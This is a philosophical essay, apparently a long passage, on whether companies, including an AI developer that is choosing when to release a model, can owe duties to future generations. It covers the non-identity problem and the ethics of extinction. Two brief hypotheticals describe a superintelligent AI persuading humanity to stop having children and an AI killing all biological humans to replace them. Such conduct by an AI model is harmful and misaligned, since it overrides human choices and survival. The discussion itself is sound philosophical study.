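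De Haan illustrates negative control with a man called John, who has a device in his brain that lets a neuroscientist stop him from changing his mind. John plans a boat trip, sees that the boat is leaking oil and tries to cancel the trip, but the neuroscientist prevents him and the oil spreads through the lake. John then sets out to rescue the fish by catching them, but comes across a pump that would clean up all the oil. This time the neuroscientist lets him change his plan, and he saves the fish. De Haan thinks it would be unfair to hold John to moral duties even then, because another person decides whether he can act on what he knows.

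A riot mob has a similar problem changing its goal. Suppose 1,500 people are rioting and 1,000 of them decide to stop and clean up. Only the riot held the group together, so the 1,000 have left the mob, and the 500 still rioting are now the mob, with the same goal as before. A minority can always preserve the old goal in this way.

A company's members are committed to a procedure for making decisions, and that procedure stays in place when the company's goals change. If the board properly votes to stop making one product and start making another, directors who voted against the change remain directors of the same company. Similarly, a company that gives up seeking profit is no longer a for-profit company, but it can still be the same organisation, with the same board and staff. On de Haan's account, an organised group can control changes to its goals, and so may qualify as a bearer of duties.

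The word "may" matters because some companies have little control over their goals. A parent company that can rewrite its subsidiary's aims at will resembles John's neuroscientist. De Haan could reply that the power is not arbitrary, since the subsidiary's staff accepted it when they joined. Even so, the subsidiary has little control over the revision, so it would make more sense to look for the duty in the larger group that includes the parent.

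A company also needs time to change its purpose. Collins and de Haan describe a company founded to make a profit from phones. It could make one or two niche models without minerals that fund armed conflict, but it couldn't make all its phones that way and still make a profit. Its contracts, investments and specialised staff prevent it from changing its purpose soon enough. This might partly excuse what the company does in its first year, but it is a much weaker excuse for neglecting people born in 2100, because the company has more than seventy years to change.

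### Values chosen by the founders

The phone company's founders chose its purpose before the company existed, so it may seem unfair to blame the company for acting on that purpose.

Alfred Mele describes a similar case involving a person. A dean wants a philosophy professor called Beth to work harder, so he hires brainwashers to replace her values with those of an industrious colleague. Many philosophers think Beth is not responsible for what she does next, because they are historicists, who think responsibility depends partly on how someone came to be the way she is. If the founders did to the company what the dean did to Beth, a historicist seems bound to excuse the company too.

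Collins and de Haan want to excuse Beth but not the company, for two reasons. The first is that an organisation should expect people to try to manipulate it, because other people design and run it, whereas a professor like Beth has no reason to take precautions against being brainwashed by her dean. Their example is a clothing company set up to pay its workers fairly. Its owners decide to sell its shares to the public without consulting the company, and it comes under pressure to maximise profit and ends up using sweatshops. It could have protected itself by writing fair production into its constitution, which would have bound the new shareholders.

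The phone company could not have protected itself against its founders, because it did not exist yet. Here Collins and de Haan rely on their other argument, that the founders left the company to decide how to pursue its purpose. The company still deliberated about how to produce its phones, whereas Beth's brainwashing was so thorough that she had no such discretion.

This justifies blaming the phone company for what it could have done differently, such as buying more of these minerals than it needed or never looking for another supplier. It less clearly justifies blaming the company for using the minerals at all, since the company could not have avoided them entirely while keeping the purpose it was given. Collins and de Haan reply that it could have refused in each particular instance. But a person who must break one of ten promises could also have kept any particular one, and we would not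 usually blame her for failing to keep all ten.

Writing good values into a constitution also has a drawback. Suppose the founders of an AI developer bind it permanently to release its safety research because they believe openness protects future people. Thirty years later, the research is helping criminals build weapons. The company knows it has a moral reason to stop releasing it, but if nobody can amend the constitution, the company can't act on that reason and so lacks the positive control that de Haan requires on this matter. It would be safer to make the commitment hard for a committee to drop under commercial pressure but possible to revise through a slow, public procedure.

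### Would a responsible company get a vote?

In *Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote?*, the business ethicist John Hasnas (2018) argues that if Pettit is right that companies are moral agents, they should have the right to vote as well as duties. Pettit holds that companies are responsible because they have autonomy, moral judgment and self-control. Hasnas argues that any party with these capacities is subject to the law, and that on the conception of democracy most liberal theorists support, everyone subject to the law is entitled to vote.

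Pettit cannot easily reply that a company's members already have votes, because he thinks a company can reach judgments that none of its members shares. The members' votes would not express those judgments.

List's answer is that a company can have duties without having rights of the same kind as a person's. Some rights exist because they are useful to others, like a doctor's professional rights. Companies can have these, and their rights to own property, hire staff and go to court are of this sort. Other rights belong to beings that matter for their own sake, and List thinks that only a being capable of experience can matter in that way. He rejects moral agency as the test because great apes would fail it, and simple agency because self-driving cars would pass. Companies lack the dense internal feedback that neuroscientists associate with consciousness, so he concludes that they have no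 rights of this second sort. (Not everyone is so sure. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.)

An example from Leffler supports List. A president must settle a wage dispute in which employees want a 5% rise and companies want to invest the money instead. Both outcomes would satisfy the same amount of desire, and neither would have other important effects. If companies' desires counted equally, the president might as well toss a coin, but it seems obvious that she should side with the employees.

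List's answer does not quite meet Hasnas's argument, which bases the right to vote on being subject to the law rather than on having experiences. To reject the conclusion, List has to deny that being subject to the law is enough. Tourists must obey the laws of the countries they visit, but hardly anyone thinks they should vote there. Hasnas could limit his principle to those who are permanently subject to the law. List would then have to say that the vote exists to protect the interests of people who matter for their own sake, and that a company has no interests of that kind. This seems the right reply, and it would also prevent people from gaining extra votes by founding more companies.

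### Making the answer depend on design

Whether a company can bear duties seems to depend largely on how people have built it, which gives companies a bad incentive. If a firm that cannot make moral judgments is not fit to be blamed, it may be better off without an ethics panel. Collins and de Haan observe that many organisations have economic or social incentives never to take moral responsibility, and that these organisations commit the worst offences.

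List proposes to license companies for dangerous work only if they can make moral judgments and act on them. This would remove much of the incentive to escape blame by being badly organised, because a badly organised company could not get a licence. He compares the scheme to accrediting universities. If a licensed company later did wrong, courts could fine it, restrict its operations or ban it for a time, much as they take away a criminal's liberty.

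List does not work out the details, and the hardest would probably be the test itself. An inspector can check that an ethics panel exists and read its minutes, but would find it harder to tell whether the panel could stop a release worth billions, especially at a new company with no record. A licence also would not make a company behave well, since it certifies only that the company can respond to moral reasons, and people who can do that still commit crimes.

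In "Corporate Agency and Possible Futures" (2019), Tim Mulgan requires more than the ability to respond to moral reasons. He grants full moral personhood only to groups that are reliably disposed to respond to those reasons as they should. An AI developer whose board usually overrules its excellent ethics panel might get List's licence, but Mulgan would not count it as a full moral person.

Mulgan asks which theory of corporate agency would best help future people deal with powerful corporate groups, whereas most philosophers in this debate test theories against present-day cases such as the ferry disaster. Those future people might inherit a broken world, with too little left to meet everyone's basic needs, or a digital one without humans. He wants a theory that would serve people well across the whole range of possible futures, and especially one that would help them avoid a world dominated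 by corporate groups with no regard for human beings.

Suppose that in a broken future one company controls a region's water. A theory that treated every organised group as a full moral person would let the company compete with thirsty people for a share of the water. A theory on which only individuals can do wrong might leave those people with nobody to accuse, if the company's policy had built up over decades and no living employee was much to blame. On Mulgan's account, the company would have to earn its standing by treating people decently. In a digital future it might be impossible to tell which beings are conscious, but a test based on how a group responds to moral reasons would still be usable.

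An individualist can object that a theory may be useful to our descendants and still be false. List made much the same point about responsibility gaps. Mulgan's method is more persuasive if moral personhood is partly a status that societies grant, like legal personhood, because it then makes sense to ask which rule for granting it would have the best results.

Limiting duties to full moral persons would also benefit the worst companies, because a company that reliably ignored moral reasons would have no duties. Mulgan's standard therefore works better as a condition for privileges than for duties. A company could owe something to the people of 2100 as soon as it was able to take their interests into account, but it would have to show that it reliably did so before anyone treated it as a full moral person.

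## Can anyone have a duty to people who do not exist yet?

A company that can weigh moral reasons still needs someone to owe its duties to, and people who will be born in 2100 do not exist yet. The nine directors face the same difficulty as individuals, and so does a farmer who buries a leaking drum of pesticide on his land. The objection that nobody can owe anything to someone who does not exist is separate from the non-identity problem, and answering one does not answer the other.

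### A duty with nobody to receive it

Dennis Earl (2011), in *Ontology and the Paradox of Future Generations*, presents the first objection as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. We have duties to future generations.
2. Future generations do not exist.
3. We can have a duty to someone only if that person exists.

Each claim is plausible on its own. Earl rejects the first and keeps the other two. He treats the same argument about rights as a separate paradox, because someone might think we have duties to things that have no rights, as we perhaps do to the natural environment.

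Earl's daughter was five when he wrote, so she will be 85 in 2091. He accepts that he already has duties to her that concern her old age, such as not polluting the air she will breathe. She may have a daughter who will breathe the same air in 2091. But Earl concludes that he owes this granddaughter nothing because she does not exist, just as he owes nothing to sons because he has none.

One reply is that future people do exist. The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought that past and future people are as real as we are, just as distant places are as real as this one. Earl answers that his second claim is about existing now, and that even on Quine's view of time his daughter does not now exist as an old woman. He also rejects the idea that future people already exist as potential people. He is potentially a man in his seventies, but that does not entitle him to a pensioners' discount today.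 He does not think it helps to treat a future generation as a set of empty posts that people will one day fill, because a set of posts is an abstract object, like a number, and it is odd to owe anything to an abstract object.

Earl's answer to Quine protects the second claim, but the third must now mean that we can have duties only to people who exist *now*, which is much less obvious than it first seemed. Nothing Earl does can hurt his sons, who never exist at any time, but he can hurt his granddaughter, who will exist. Derek Parfit gave the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. The delay does not seem to matter. The standard reply to the non-existence objection fits this case well: people will have rights once they exist, and we can violate those rights by what we do today. Earl's principle would also rule out duties to the dead,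 although many people think they owe it to a dead parent to keep a promise they made at the bedside.

Earl considers replacing his third claim with the looser claim that the person must exist now or in the future, but objects that nobody has given it independent support. The broken glass example seems to provide some. Earl could reply that leaving glass in a wood breaks an undirected duty, like the duties he thinks we have not to waste water or fuel. But such a duty is owed to neither child, so it does not explain why the one who was cut has a complaint that her uninjured friend lacks.

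Another argument for denying rights to future people depends on what a right is. According to the will theory, which H. L. A. Hart and Hillel Steiner have defended, having a right means having a kind of control over someone else's duty, so that you can enforce or waive it. People born in 2100 cannot enforce or waive the duties of directors who are already dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with the interest theory, on which a right protects its holder's interests whether or not she can enforce it. The usual objection to the will theory is that it would also deny rights to babies, who cannot enforce or waive duties either. A will theorist can let guardians do this for them, but then a trustee could do it for future people, and several philosophers have proposed official posts of roughly that kind.

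It also doesn't matter much that nobody knows who the people of 2100 will be. A driver going round a blind bend owes care to any cyclist who may be there, whoever that cyclist is. The directors can be sure that people in 2100 will need clean water and working hospitals, and they can work out from that what to be careful about.

Earl's position makes less practical difference than it may appear to. He could still hold that the directors ought to delay the release, because of an undirected duty or because of what they owe to people already alive. But he would have to accept that the company never owed anything to a woman injured in 2126.

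### The non-identity problem

Suppose the AI developer can release its model now, or test it for five years and release it in 2031. An early release gives people alive today cheaper medical care, but it leaves hospitals and water companies with fragile systems that later generations cannot easily replace. If we score the quality of a life out of 100, with any score above zero meaning that the life is worth living, the average life in 2126 will score 60 if the company releases early and 80 if it waits.

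The early release looks like a wrong to the people of 2126. The non-identity problem, which is chiefly Parfit's, is an argument that it is not:

1. The release date affects where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive children.
2. A particular person can come only from a particular egg and sperm. If her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child.
3. So the two release dates lead to different children, who have different children in turn, and by 2126 almost nobody alive after an early release would have existed after a late one.
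4. The people alive in 2126 after an early release have lives worth living.
5. So almost none of them are worse off than if the company had waited, because in that case they would never have existed.
6. An act is wrong only if it makes some existing or future person worse off than that person would otherwise have been.
7. So, as far as almost everyone alive in 2126 is concerned, the company did nothing wrong by releasing early.

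One of these people might be Lena, born in 2100. If the company had waited, she would not have had reliable water, because somebody else would have been born instead and had it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* makes the same point about environmental policy: the responsible choice very probably brings a different and better-off set of people into existence, without making any particular person better off.

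Even changes much smaller than a new technology affect who is born, so the third step is less far-fetched than it may seem. The European Commission has estimated that the Erasmus programme, which pays for students to spend time at foreign universities, may have led to more than a million births. Most of those people would probably not exist if one of their parents had stayed at home. Parfit asked how many people could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

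The argument does not apply to every harm. Children conceived before the release date could affect who is born will exist either way, so if the model injures them, they are worse off than they would have been. Later decisions can also harm people who exist because of earlier ones. If the company discovers the flaw in 2110, Lena is already ten, so doing nothing leaves her worse off than a repair would. George Sher has applied this idea to historical injustice, arguing that failing to put right an old wrong can be a new wrong to people who owe their existence to the old one. This reasoning may give Lena a complaint against whoever is running the company in 2110, but not against the directors of 2026.

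Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the possible responses, is that the argument gets the probabilities wrong. Before the board votes, the chance that Lena will ever be born is tiny whichever date it chooses, say one in a trillion. An early release gives her that chance of a life worth 60, while waiting gives her about the same chance of a life worth 80, so the early release is the worse prospect for her. But by 2126 Lena has been born despite those odds, and if the company had waited, she almost certainly would not have been. The early release also worsened the prospects of countless people who are never born, and hardly anyone thinks the board wronged them.

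### Harm without a comparison

We usually say that someone has been harmed if she is worse off than she was before, or than she would otherwise have been. Neither comparison works for Lena, because she did not exist yet in 2026 and the alternative for her was never to exist.

Lukas Meyer and several other philosophers instead define harm by a threshold. On this view, an act harms a person if it leaves her below a minimum that everyone is entitled to, even if she would not otherwise have existed. It must also be true that she would not be in that state without the act and that, if some harm was unavoidable, the agent failed to keep it as small as possible. If the flawed model leaves Lena without safe water, and safe water is part of the minimum, the company has harmed her because she is worse off than she ought to be, even if she could not have been better off.

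Parfit would naturally respond that Lena is glad to be alive, so she would waive any right the early release violated. James Woodward's 1986 work on the non-identity problem suggests why this may not be enough. Suppose an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because he is black, and the plane crashes and kills everyone on board. He is much better off for having missed the flight, and may be very glad he did, but the airline still violated his rights.

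The example shows that an act can wrong someone whom it benefits overall. But the airline could have respected the man's rights by selling him a ticket, whereas the company had no way to give Lena a safe water supply in 2126. If it had waited, there would have been no Lena to supply. A defender of the threshold can compare the early release to making a promise that you know you won't be able to keep. Once you have made it, you may have no way to do right by the other person, and that was a reason not to make it. I think this comparison

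 is fair, as long as the wrong lies in knowingly creating a claim that nobody will be able to meet.

It is harder to decide where to set the threshold. If it is the average of Lena's contemporaries, no level of misery counts as harm so long as everyone shares it. If it is the average of people alive today, it depends on how rich we happen to be. A rule that gave priority to the worst off, regardless of their number, could require enormous sacrifices now for tiny gains spread over all later generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports a minimum high enough to meet basic needs such as food.

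Suppose that minimum is 40 on the scale. Lena falls below it if her water supply fails. But most people alive in 2126 will have lives worth around 60, so the early release does not harm them, even though it produced a much worse world than the company could have left. Raising the minimum to 70 would count them as harmed, but it would also mean that many parents today, and perhaps nearly all parents in history, harmed their children by having them.

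A threshold also misses some ordinary harms. A thief who takes a new convertible from a rich man's garage does not push him below any plausible minimum, but plainly harms him. The obvious repair is to say that an act harms someone if it either leaves her below the minimum or makes her worse off than she would have been. This has an awkward consequence, which one of Parfit's examples brings out. A government can afford only one of two medical programmes:

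- Pregnancy testing finds fetuses with a condition that causes a disability, and doctors treat them.
- Preconception testing finds women who would pass on the same condition, and doctors advise them to wait at least two months and have a harmless treatment first.

Both programmes would prevent the disability equally often. Cancelling pregnancy testing leaves particular children worse off than they would have been, whereas cancelling the other programme changes which children are born. Parfit thinks it makes no moral difference which one the government cancels. On the combined definition, both decisions leave children below the minimum if the disability is severe. Cancelling pregnancy testing also makes those same children worse off, so there seem to be two objections to it and only one to cancelling the other programme. By the same reasoning, people conceived before the AI developer's release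 would have a stronger complaint than Lena has about the same injury. Someone who agrees with Parfit will take that as a reason to reject the combined definition or to deny that the second objection adds to the first.

### Wronged but not harmed

Rahul Kumar gives up the claim that the company harmed Lena but argues that it could still have wronged her. As a contractualist, he thinks right and wrong depend on principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. On this view, the company wronged her if it didn't treat her as those principles require. A drunk driver who swerves past a pedestrian without touching her has wronged her, because she was entitled to more care than he took. This is true even if the fright made her miss a train that later crashed.

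The care people are entitled to expect does not depend on who they are. Anyone who relies on a hospital in 2126 is entitled to expect that the people who built its systems took reasonable precautions. Lena is in that position, so the company wronged her if it did not take them. The conclusion would be the same if her life were worth 30 instead of 60, which is an advantage over the threshold view.

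It is hard to decide which principles Lena could reasonably reject. A principle that forbade early releases would have prevented her existence, so it is not clear why she should prefer it. Kumar can answer that we should assess principles from the general position of people who depend on old equipment, without asking how each of them came to exist. A critic will say that "people who exist only because of the early release" is a general position too. Kumar probably has a reason to leave it out, because nobody could use a principle that depended on unknowable facts about ancestry. Even so, Lena's complaint is weaker than an ordinary one, because if she was wronged but not harmed, it is hard to say what would compensate her.

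### What generations owe each other

Janna Thompson starts with relationships instead of individuals. People want their successors to carry out their wills, look after their graves and keep the institutions they built. Thompson argues that if we make such demands on those who come after us, we must honour similar demands from those who came before us, and leave our successors with institutions in good enough order for them to do their part.

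These duties attach to a place in a continuing community, so the non-identity problem does not undermine them. A retiring headteacher owes her successor an honest set of accounts, whoever gets the job and even if her own choices affected who applied. Māori philosophers have a related idea in *whakapapa*, a network of descent that connects past, present and future beings and gives people responsibilities within it.

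Thompson's account works best for a community with shared institutions, such as a country. A model that an American company releases may end up in hospitals in Kenya and water systems in Peru, and it is doubtful that the company's directors belong to a single continuing community with the people who will use those hospitals and water systems in 2126. Thompson could extend the community to all of humanity, but the demands that make her theory persuasive, such as maintaining a particular library or repaying a national debt, are much easier to find within a country.

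### A worse outcome for nobody in particular

Parfit instead rejected the sixth step, that an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off. He held that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than the people who would have lived in their place. The early release leads to lives worth 60 where there could have been lives worth 80, so its outcome is worse. That is a reason to wait, whether or not Lena has a complaint.

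This is the simplest reply, and it applies whenever the two populations are the same size. But a change that affects who is born will usually also affect how many people are born. One way to compare populations of different sizes is to add up the value of all the lives in each. Ten billion people with lives worth 80 make a total of 800 billion. A trillion people with lives worth 1, barely worth living, make a total of 1,000 billion, so the second world counts as better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Comparing averages avoids it, but then a couple would make the world worse by having a happy child whose life was slightly below average.

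Parfit hoped for a theory, which he called Theory X, that would solve the non-identity problem without consequences like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes finding one as a critical challenge for moral philosophy. The directors can make this decision without Theory X because waiting leads to higher total and average wellbeing. Even if the early release leads to a population 1% larger, its total wellbeing is only 60.6 for every 80 from waiting. They would need Theory X to choose between futures with very different population sizes.

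### If nobody comes after

Suppose the model's failure ends the human race. The answer to Earl relied on future people existing one day. In this case they won't, so the replies that supported Lena's complaint no longer apply.

Extinction would still wrong many people if it killed them. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Almost everyone agrees that the process would be terrible if it involved mass suffering and early death. On what Torres calls equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad. On further-loss views, the loss of everything that would have come later is also bad. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without us, though nearly all oppose killing anyone to bring that about.

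Torres describes a case on which these views disagree. An AI far more intelligent than people persuades everyone, by honest argument, not to have children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. On an equivalence view, which Torres accepts with some qualifications, nothing bad has happened. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

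Elizabeth Finneron-Burns uses contractualism to reach a conclusion close to the equivalence view. She considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, because only people who exist at some time can reject a principle. If a principle allowing extinction had no involuntary bad effects on existing people, nobody could reasonably reject it.

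Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that this assumes that people who never exist cannot have a claim to exist. They think nothing in contractualism itself rules such claims out. But if possible people have these claims, a couple who stop at two children are refusing a third child's claim, though presumably the parents' own interests could outweigh it. Contractualists usually compare complaints one at a time, so trillions of such claims need not add up to an overwhelming demand. Even so, many people will find it easier to believe that extinction wrongs no future people than that contraception overrides somebody's claim.

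Human extinction would be a vast loss if we add up the lives that could have been lived. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a steady population and lifetimes of a hundred years, about 500 trillion more people could live. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then be worth 500 million lives on average. This reasoning makes an undirected duty to prevent extinction extremely strong, but it also allows the interests of everyone alive today to count for almost nothing compared with a tiny change in the risk of extinction.

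We can value human survival without counting lives. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen points out that billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, many of them horribly and too soon. Unlike in an extinction, others will survive them. Johann Frick argues in *On the survival of humanity* (2017) that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as a natural wonder or a great work of art may be, and that the right response to such value is to sustain it. You can have good reason to preserve the last coral reef without having any reason to make as many reefs as possible.

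Frick's view therefore allows us to care about survival without wanting the largest possible population. But it depends on what "humanity" is. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns observes that people often seem to mean something like a corporate entity, separate from its members. Humanity is not a group agent, because it has no procedure for making decisions. But Frick needs it only to be valuable, and a reef can be valuable without being an agent. It is harder to say what would count as humanity's survival. Torres notes that some philosophers use "human" to include any descendants with at least our moral status, even if they are not biological. On that definition, an AI that killed every biological human and took our place might not have caused human extinction. Two directors who both promise to preserve humanity could therefore mean different things.

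Toby Handfield doubts that impartial reasons like Frick's will always favour survival. Our species will end one day, and he expects the main reasons for delaying that to come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Impartial reasons may eventually favour ending it sooner. Handfield is writing about how the species should finally end, so his argument does little to justify risking extinction this century.

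Two recent accounts explain the wrong of risking extinction by its effects on people who are alive now. Samuel Scheffler, who returned to the subject in 2025, argues that much of what we value presupposes that others will come after us, so the prospect of extinction would damage our lives even if none of us were killed. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in a project that needed another fifty years. Catriona McKinnon (2025) goes further, arguing that creating or speeding up a possible cause of extinction undermines human security even if the extinction never happens. If she is right, a company that builds something with a real chance of killing everyone wrongs living people as soon as it builds it, even if no disaster follows. She would still need to say how large the chance must be, since nearly every new technology carries some remote risk of disaster.

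The table below compares the main accounts. "Already conceived" means conceived before the company's decision could affect who was born. The last column covers only the later generations that never exist, not anyone the extinction kills or hurts.

| Account | Harm to people already conceived | Different people with worse but good lives | Different people with lives not worth living | No people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
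| Earl's principle | The people hurt | No one, though the company may break an undirected duty | No one, though the company may break an undirected duty | No one, though the company may break an undirected duty |
| Comparison with how people would otherwise have fared | The people hurt | No one | Those people, but only if a life can be worse than never existing | No one |
| Meyer's threshold | Those who fall below the minimum; on the combined definition, everyone hurt | No one, if they all stay above the minimum | Those people | No one |
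| Kumar's contractualism | The people hurt, if the company took too little care | Those people, if the company took too little care | Those people | No one |
| Thompson's duties between generations | The people hurt, if they belong to the same community | Successors in the community, if they inherit damaged institutions | Successors in the community | Past and present people whose projects depended on successors |
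| Parfit's undirected duty | No one need be; the outcome is worse | No one; the outcome is worse | No one need be; the outcome is worse | No one; the outcome is worse if the missing lives would have been good |
| Frick's value of humanity | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | No one; something valuable for its own sake is lost |

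## Do duties to future people bind a company in the same way as a person?

In Parfit's example, a person carelessly leaves broken glass in a wood and a child later steps on it. The injury would be just as bad if a company had left the glass, but it doesn't follow that the company had the same duty to pick it up. Even if a company can weigh moral reasons, it might have fewer kinds of duties than a person does, or less strict ones.

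Stephanie Collins and the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith defend what they call parity between groups and individuals in *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations* (2016). They hold that groups able to act as agents can have the same kinds of obligation as individuals, including obligations to keep promises, avoid causing harm and help people in need. They also hold that these obligations count as heavily in what a group ought to do overall as they do for an individual. These obligations are pro tanto, meaning that each is a real reason to act but a weightier one can override it. A bank and a bus driver might therefore have equally strong duties to help but have to give very different amounts.

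Duties to future people may not bind a company in the same way as a person, because people create groups to serve their own ends. A chess club exists so that its members can play chess. If someone asks it to help pay for a sea wall that will protect the town in 2100, the treasurer can reply that this isn't what the club is for. A person couldn't say that about herself. Perhaps a group has only the duties its founders gave it, or perhaps its other duties are weaker.

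One way to defend parity is to look at what creates each obligation. A promise binds because one party gave its word and another relied on it, and a duty to repair damage binds the party that caused it. Neither obligation depends on who created that party or why. Some parents have had children mainly to get help on the farm, and those children still had the usual obligations when they grew up. The treasurer still has a point about the sea wall, since the members paid their subscriptions for chess. But a mother with $200 left for the month's food can turn away the same collectors for much the same reason, and nobody concludes that she is a different kind of moral agent.

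If companies owed less than people, people could also easily escape their duties. Suppose two sisters own a field full of leaking drums and owe their neighbours a clean-up. They could register a company, sell it the field for a dollar and so reduce what anyone owes the neighbours. An individualist can fairly reply that the sisters still owe the clean-up, but after they die the company may be the only party left to owe it.

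If the duties differ in strength, the company's may be stronger. A woman may spend her savings on learning the cello, even though the money would do more good elsewhere, because it is her life. On List's view, a company has no experiences, so it has no life of its own to protect in this way. But people do bear the burden of its good deeds, such as staff who lose their jobs and pensioners whose funds own the shares, and they can reasonably ask for some of the same latitude.

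### Four duties

The view that companies and people have the same duties to future people is easiest to accept for the duty not to harm. A chemical company that buries drums of solvent above an aquifer harms whoever drinks the water in 2126 just as a farmer who buried the same drums would, and the company probably had better advice about the risks.

The duty not to harm is harder to apply when many companies cause a harm together. Schwenkenbecher (2018), in *Why Business Firms Have Moral Obligations to Mitigate Climate Change*, applies it to greenhouse gases, even though no single firm's emissions hurt anyone by themselves. She uses Parfit's argument that acts can be wrong because of their combined effects, even if nobody could ever notice the effect of any one of them. On this view, avoidable emissions breach the duty not to harm, so a firm that accepts no other duty still has to cut them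 and can't dismiss the cuts as charity it never agreed to.

The firm might say instead that its cuts will achieve nothing if everyone else carries on. Parfit proposed that each member of a group ought to contribute if she believes that enough others will, which excuses everyone if they all expect too few others to contribute. Schwenkenbecher requires only a belief that others are likely to follow if you go first. A famous company that publicises its cuts therefore has more reason to make them than an obscure one, and she admits that a firm with no influence on anybody may have no such duty if the cuts cost it something. Her premise that climate change leaves future generations worse off than they could have been also faces the non-identity problem when applied to people born much later.

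A promise usually needs someone to accept it, and people born in 2100 can't accept one in 2026. But the chemical company can sincerely promise the town council that it will test the wells for a hundred years, which an individual could not sensibly do. The council accepts the promise, and the people who drink the water later benefit. AI developers have published commitments that may work in a similar way.

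It can be unclear who is entitled to repair. Suppose the solvent reaches the wells in 2060 and makes a woman called Rosa ill. The company refuses to compensate her, she dies in 2085, and her grandson, born in 2090, asks for the money. Thompson (2009), in *Historical Responsibility and Liberal Society*, asks how anyone else could inherit enslaved people's claim to reparation for what was done to them. Descendants who suffer from the effects have a claim to compensation for their own suffering. By that reasoning, the grandson has a good claim if he grew up drinking the same water, but a more doubtful one if he is only Rosa's heir. This difficulty doesn't make the company's duty weaker than a person's, and the company is much more likely than a person to still exist when he asks.

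People most often want to exempt companies from duties to help. Imagine that a mining company surveys a valley, decides not to dig, and notices that a dam it had nothing to do with will probably fail in about a century. A hiker who discovered this would have a duty to tell someone. The company seems to have the same duty, since sending the survey to the dam's owner would cost almost nothing. A duty to pay for a new dam is less clear, for the company and the hiker alike. Schwenkenbecher puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that companies, unlike people and states, have no duties to help, and the dam example seems to offer no reason to exempt them.

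### What managers owe the shareholders

The mining company's managers might object that the survey, and the time it takes to send it, belong to the shareholders. Milton Friedman gave the classic statement of this objection in 1970, in "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits". Friedman argued that the owners hire managers to make money. Managers who spend the company's money on good causes are being generous with somebody else's property, which the owners could have given away themselves.

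Schwenkenbecher distinguishes this from two milder positions. One is that profit comes first but other moral concerns can sometimes override it. The other is that the duty to the owners is one obligation among many and has to give way to fundamental moral demands. Business schools tend to present the choice as one between two theories. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Shareholders vs. Stakeholders Debate*, managers have a primary duty under shareholder theory to maximise shareholders' returns, while under stakeholder theory they must balance those returns against the interests of employees, customers and the local community, even if the shareholders end up with less.

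The business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster gave the best reply to Friedman in 1991. He accepted that managers act for the shareholders, but argued that people can't authorise an agent to do what they may not do themselves. He named the argument after the legal maxim that nobody can give what he doesn't have. If a shareholder may not poison a well, she can't make it permissible by hiring a manager to do it, and neither can ten thousand small shareholders. Friedman may have agreed about the well, because he wanted managers to make money within the law and "ethical custom". But ethical custom developed mostly among people who could object to how they were treated, so it may not do much to protect people living in 2126.

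The reply applies to promises and repair as well as harm, since shareholders could not break their own promises at will either. It gives weaker support to a duty to help. A shareholder may have a duty to help people in need but prefer to fulfil it by giving to a hospital of her choice, and then she hasn't authorised the managers to do it for her. The managers should still send the survey to the dam's owner, because no decent shareholder would mind, but spending a tenth of the profits on other people's dams would need a separate argument.

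In 2003, Alexei Marcoux argued that shareholders are especially vulnerable to managers, so managers must be their fiduciaries, bound to put their interests first as a guardian puts a child's. Von Kriegstein replies in *Shareholder Primacy and Deontology* that this would make it unethical for a company to sign an incomplete contract with anyone except a shareholder. An incomplete contract leaves some eventualities open, as nearly every employment contract does, and an employee whose contract doesn't cover the closure of her factory is vulnerable to managers too. Future people are in a worse position than shareholders or employees because they have no contract and no shares to sell, so vulnerability is a poor reason to put their interests last.

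One argument for putting shareholders first doesn't depend on what they deserve. The Cato Institute's *Business Ethics Gone Wrong* argues that stakeholder management undermines shareholders' property rights and discourages them from investing, because they would bear the same risk of loss with less prospect of gain. This matters to future people, who will inherit whatever today's investment builds. The argument has some force against letting managers trade profits against any interest they like. It has less force against a rule such as a ban on poisoning wells, because investors can read the rule in advance and price it in, as they already do with rules against fraud.

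### Are future people stakeholders?

Jeurissen and Keijzers's proposal in *Future Generations and Business Ethics* was a response to two environmental problems, finite energy sources and the loss of species. They thought rights theory, utilitarianism and theories of justice all support a responsibility to future generations, and that companies share in it. They counted future people as stakeholders and also wanted a "third arena", alongside government and the market, where companies and others would deliberate about how to protect future generations.

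Future people are plainly stakeholders in a company if the word covers everyone its actions affect. Daniel Arenas, in Esade's account of his research, has "serious doubts" that they are stakeholders in any way, and his doubts are reasonable if the word covers only those who can affect the company or bargain with it. Suppliers can refuse to deliver and staff can strike, but people born in 2100 have no such power over a company in 2026.

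Even on the wide definition of a stakeholder, someone has to decide how much future people count. Suppose a landfill serves a town of 20,000 and its waste stays dangerous for a thousand years. If the town stays the same size and people live for eighty years, it will have about 250,000 future residents in that time. They would outnumber the living residents by more than twelve to one, so managers who gave everyone's interests equal weight could hardly ever favour the living when the two groups' interests conflicted. Managers who gave future residents less weight would need a reason for choosing one discount over another, and calling future residents stakeholders doesn't provide one.

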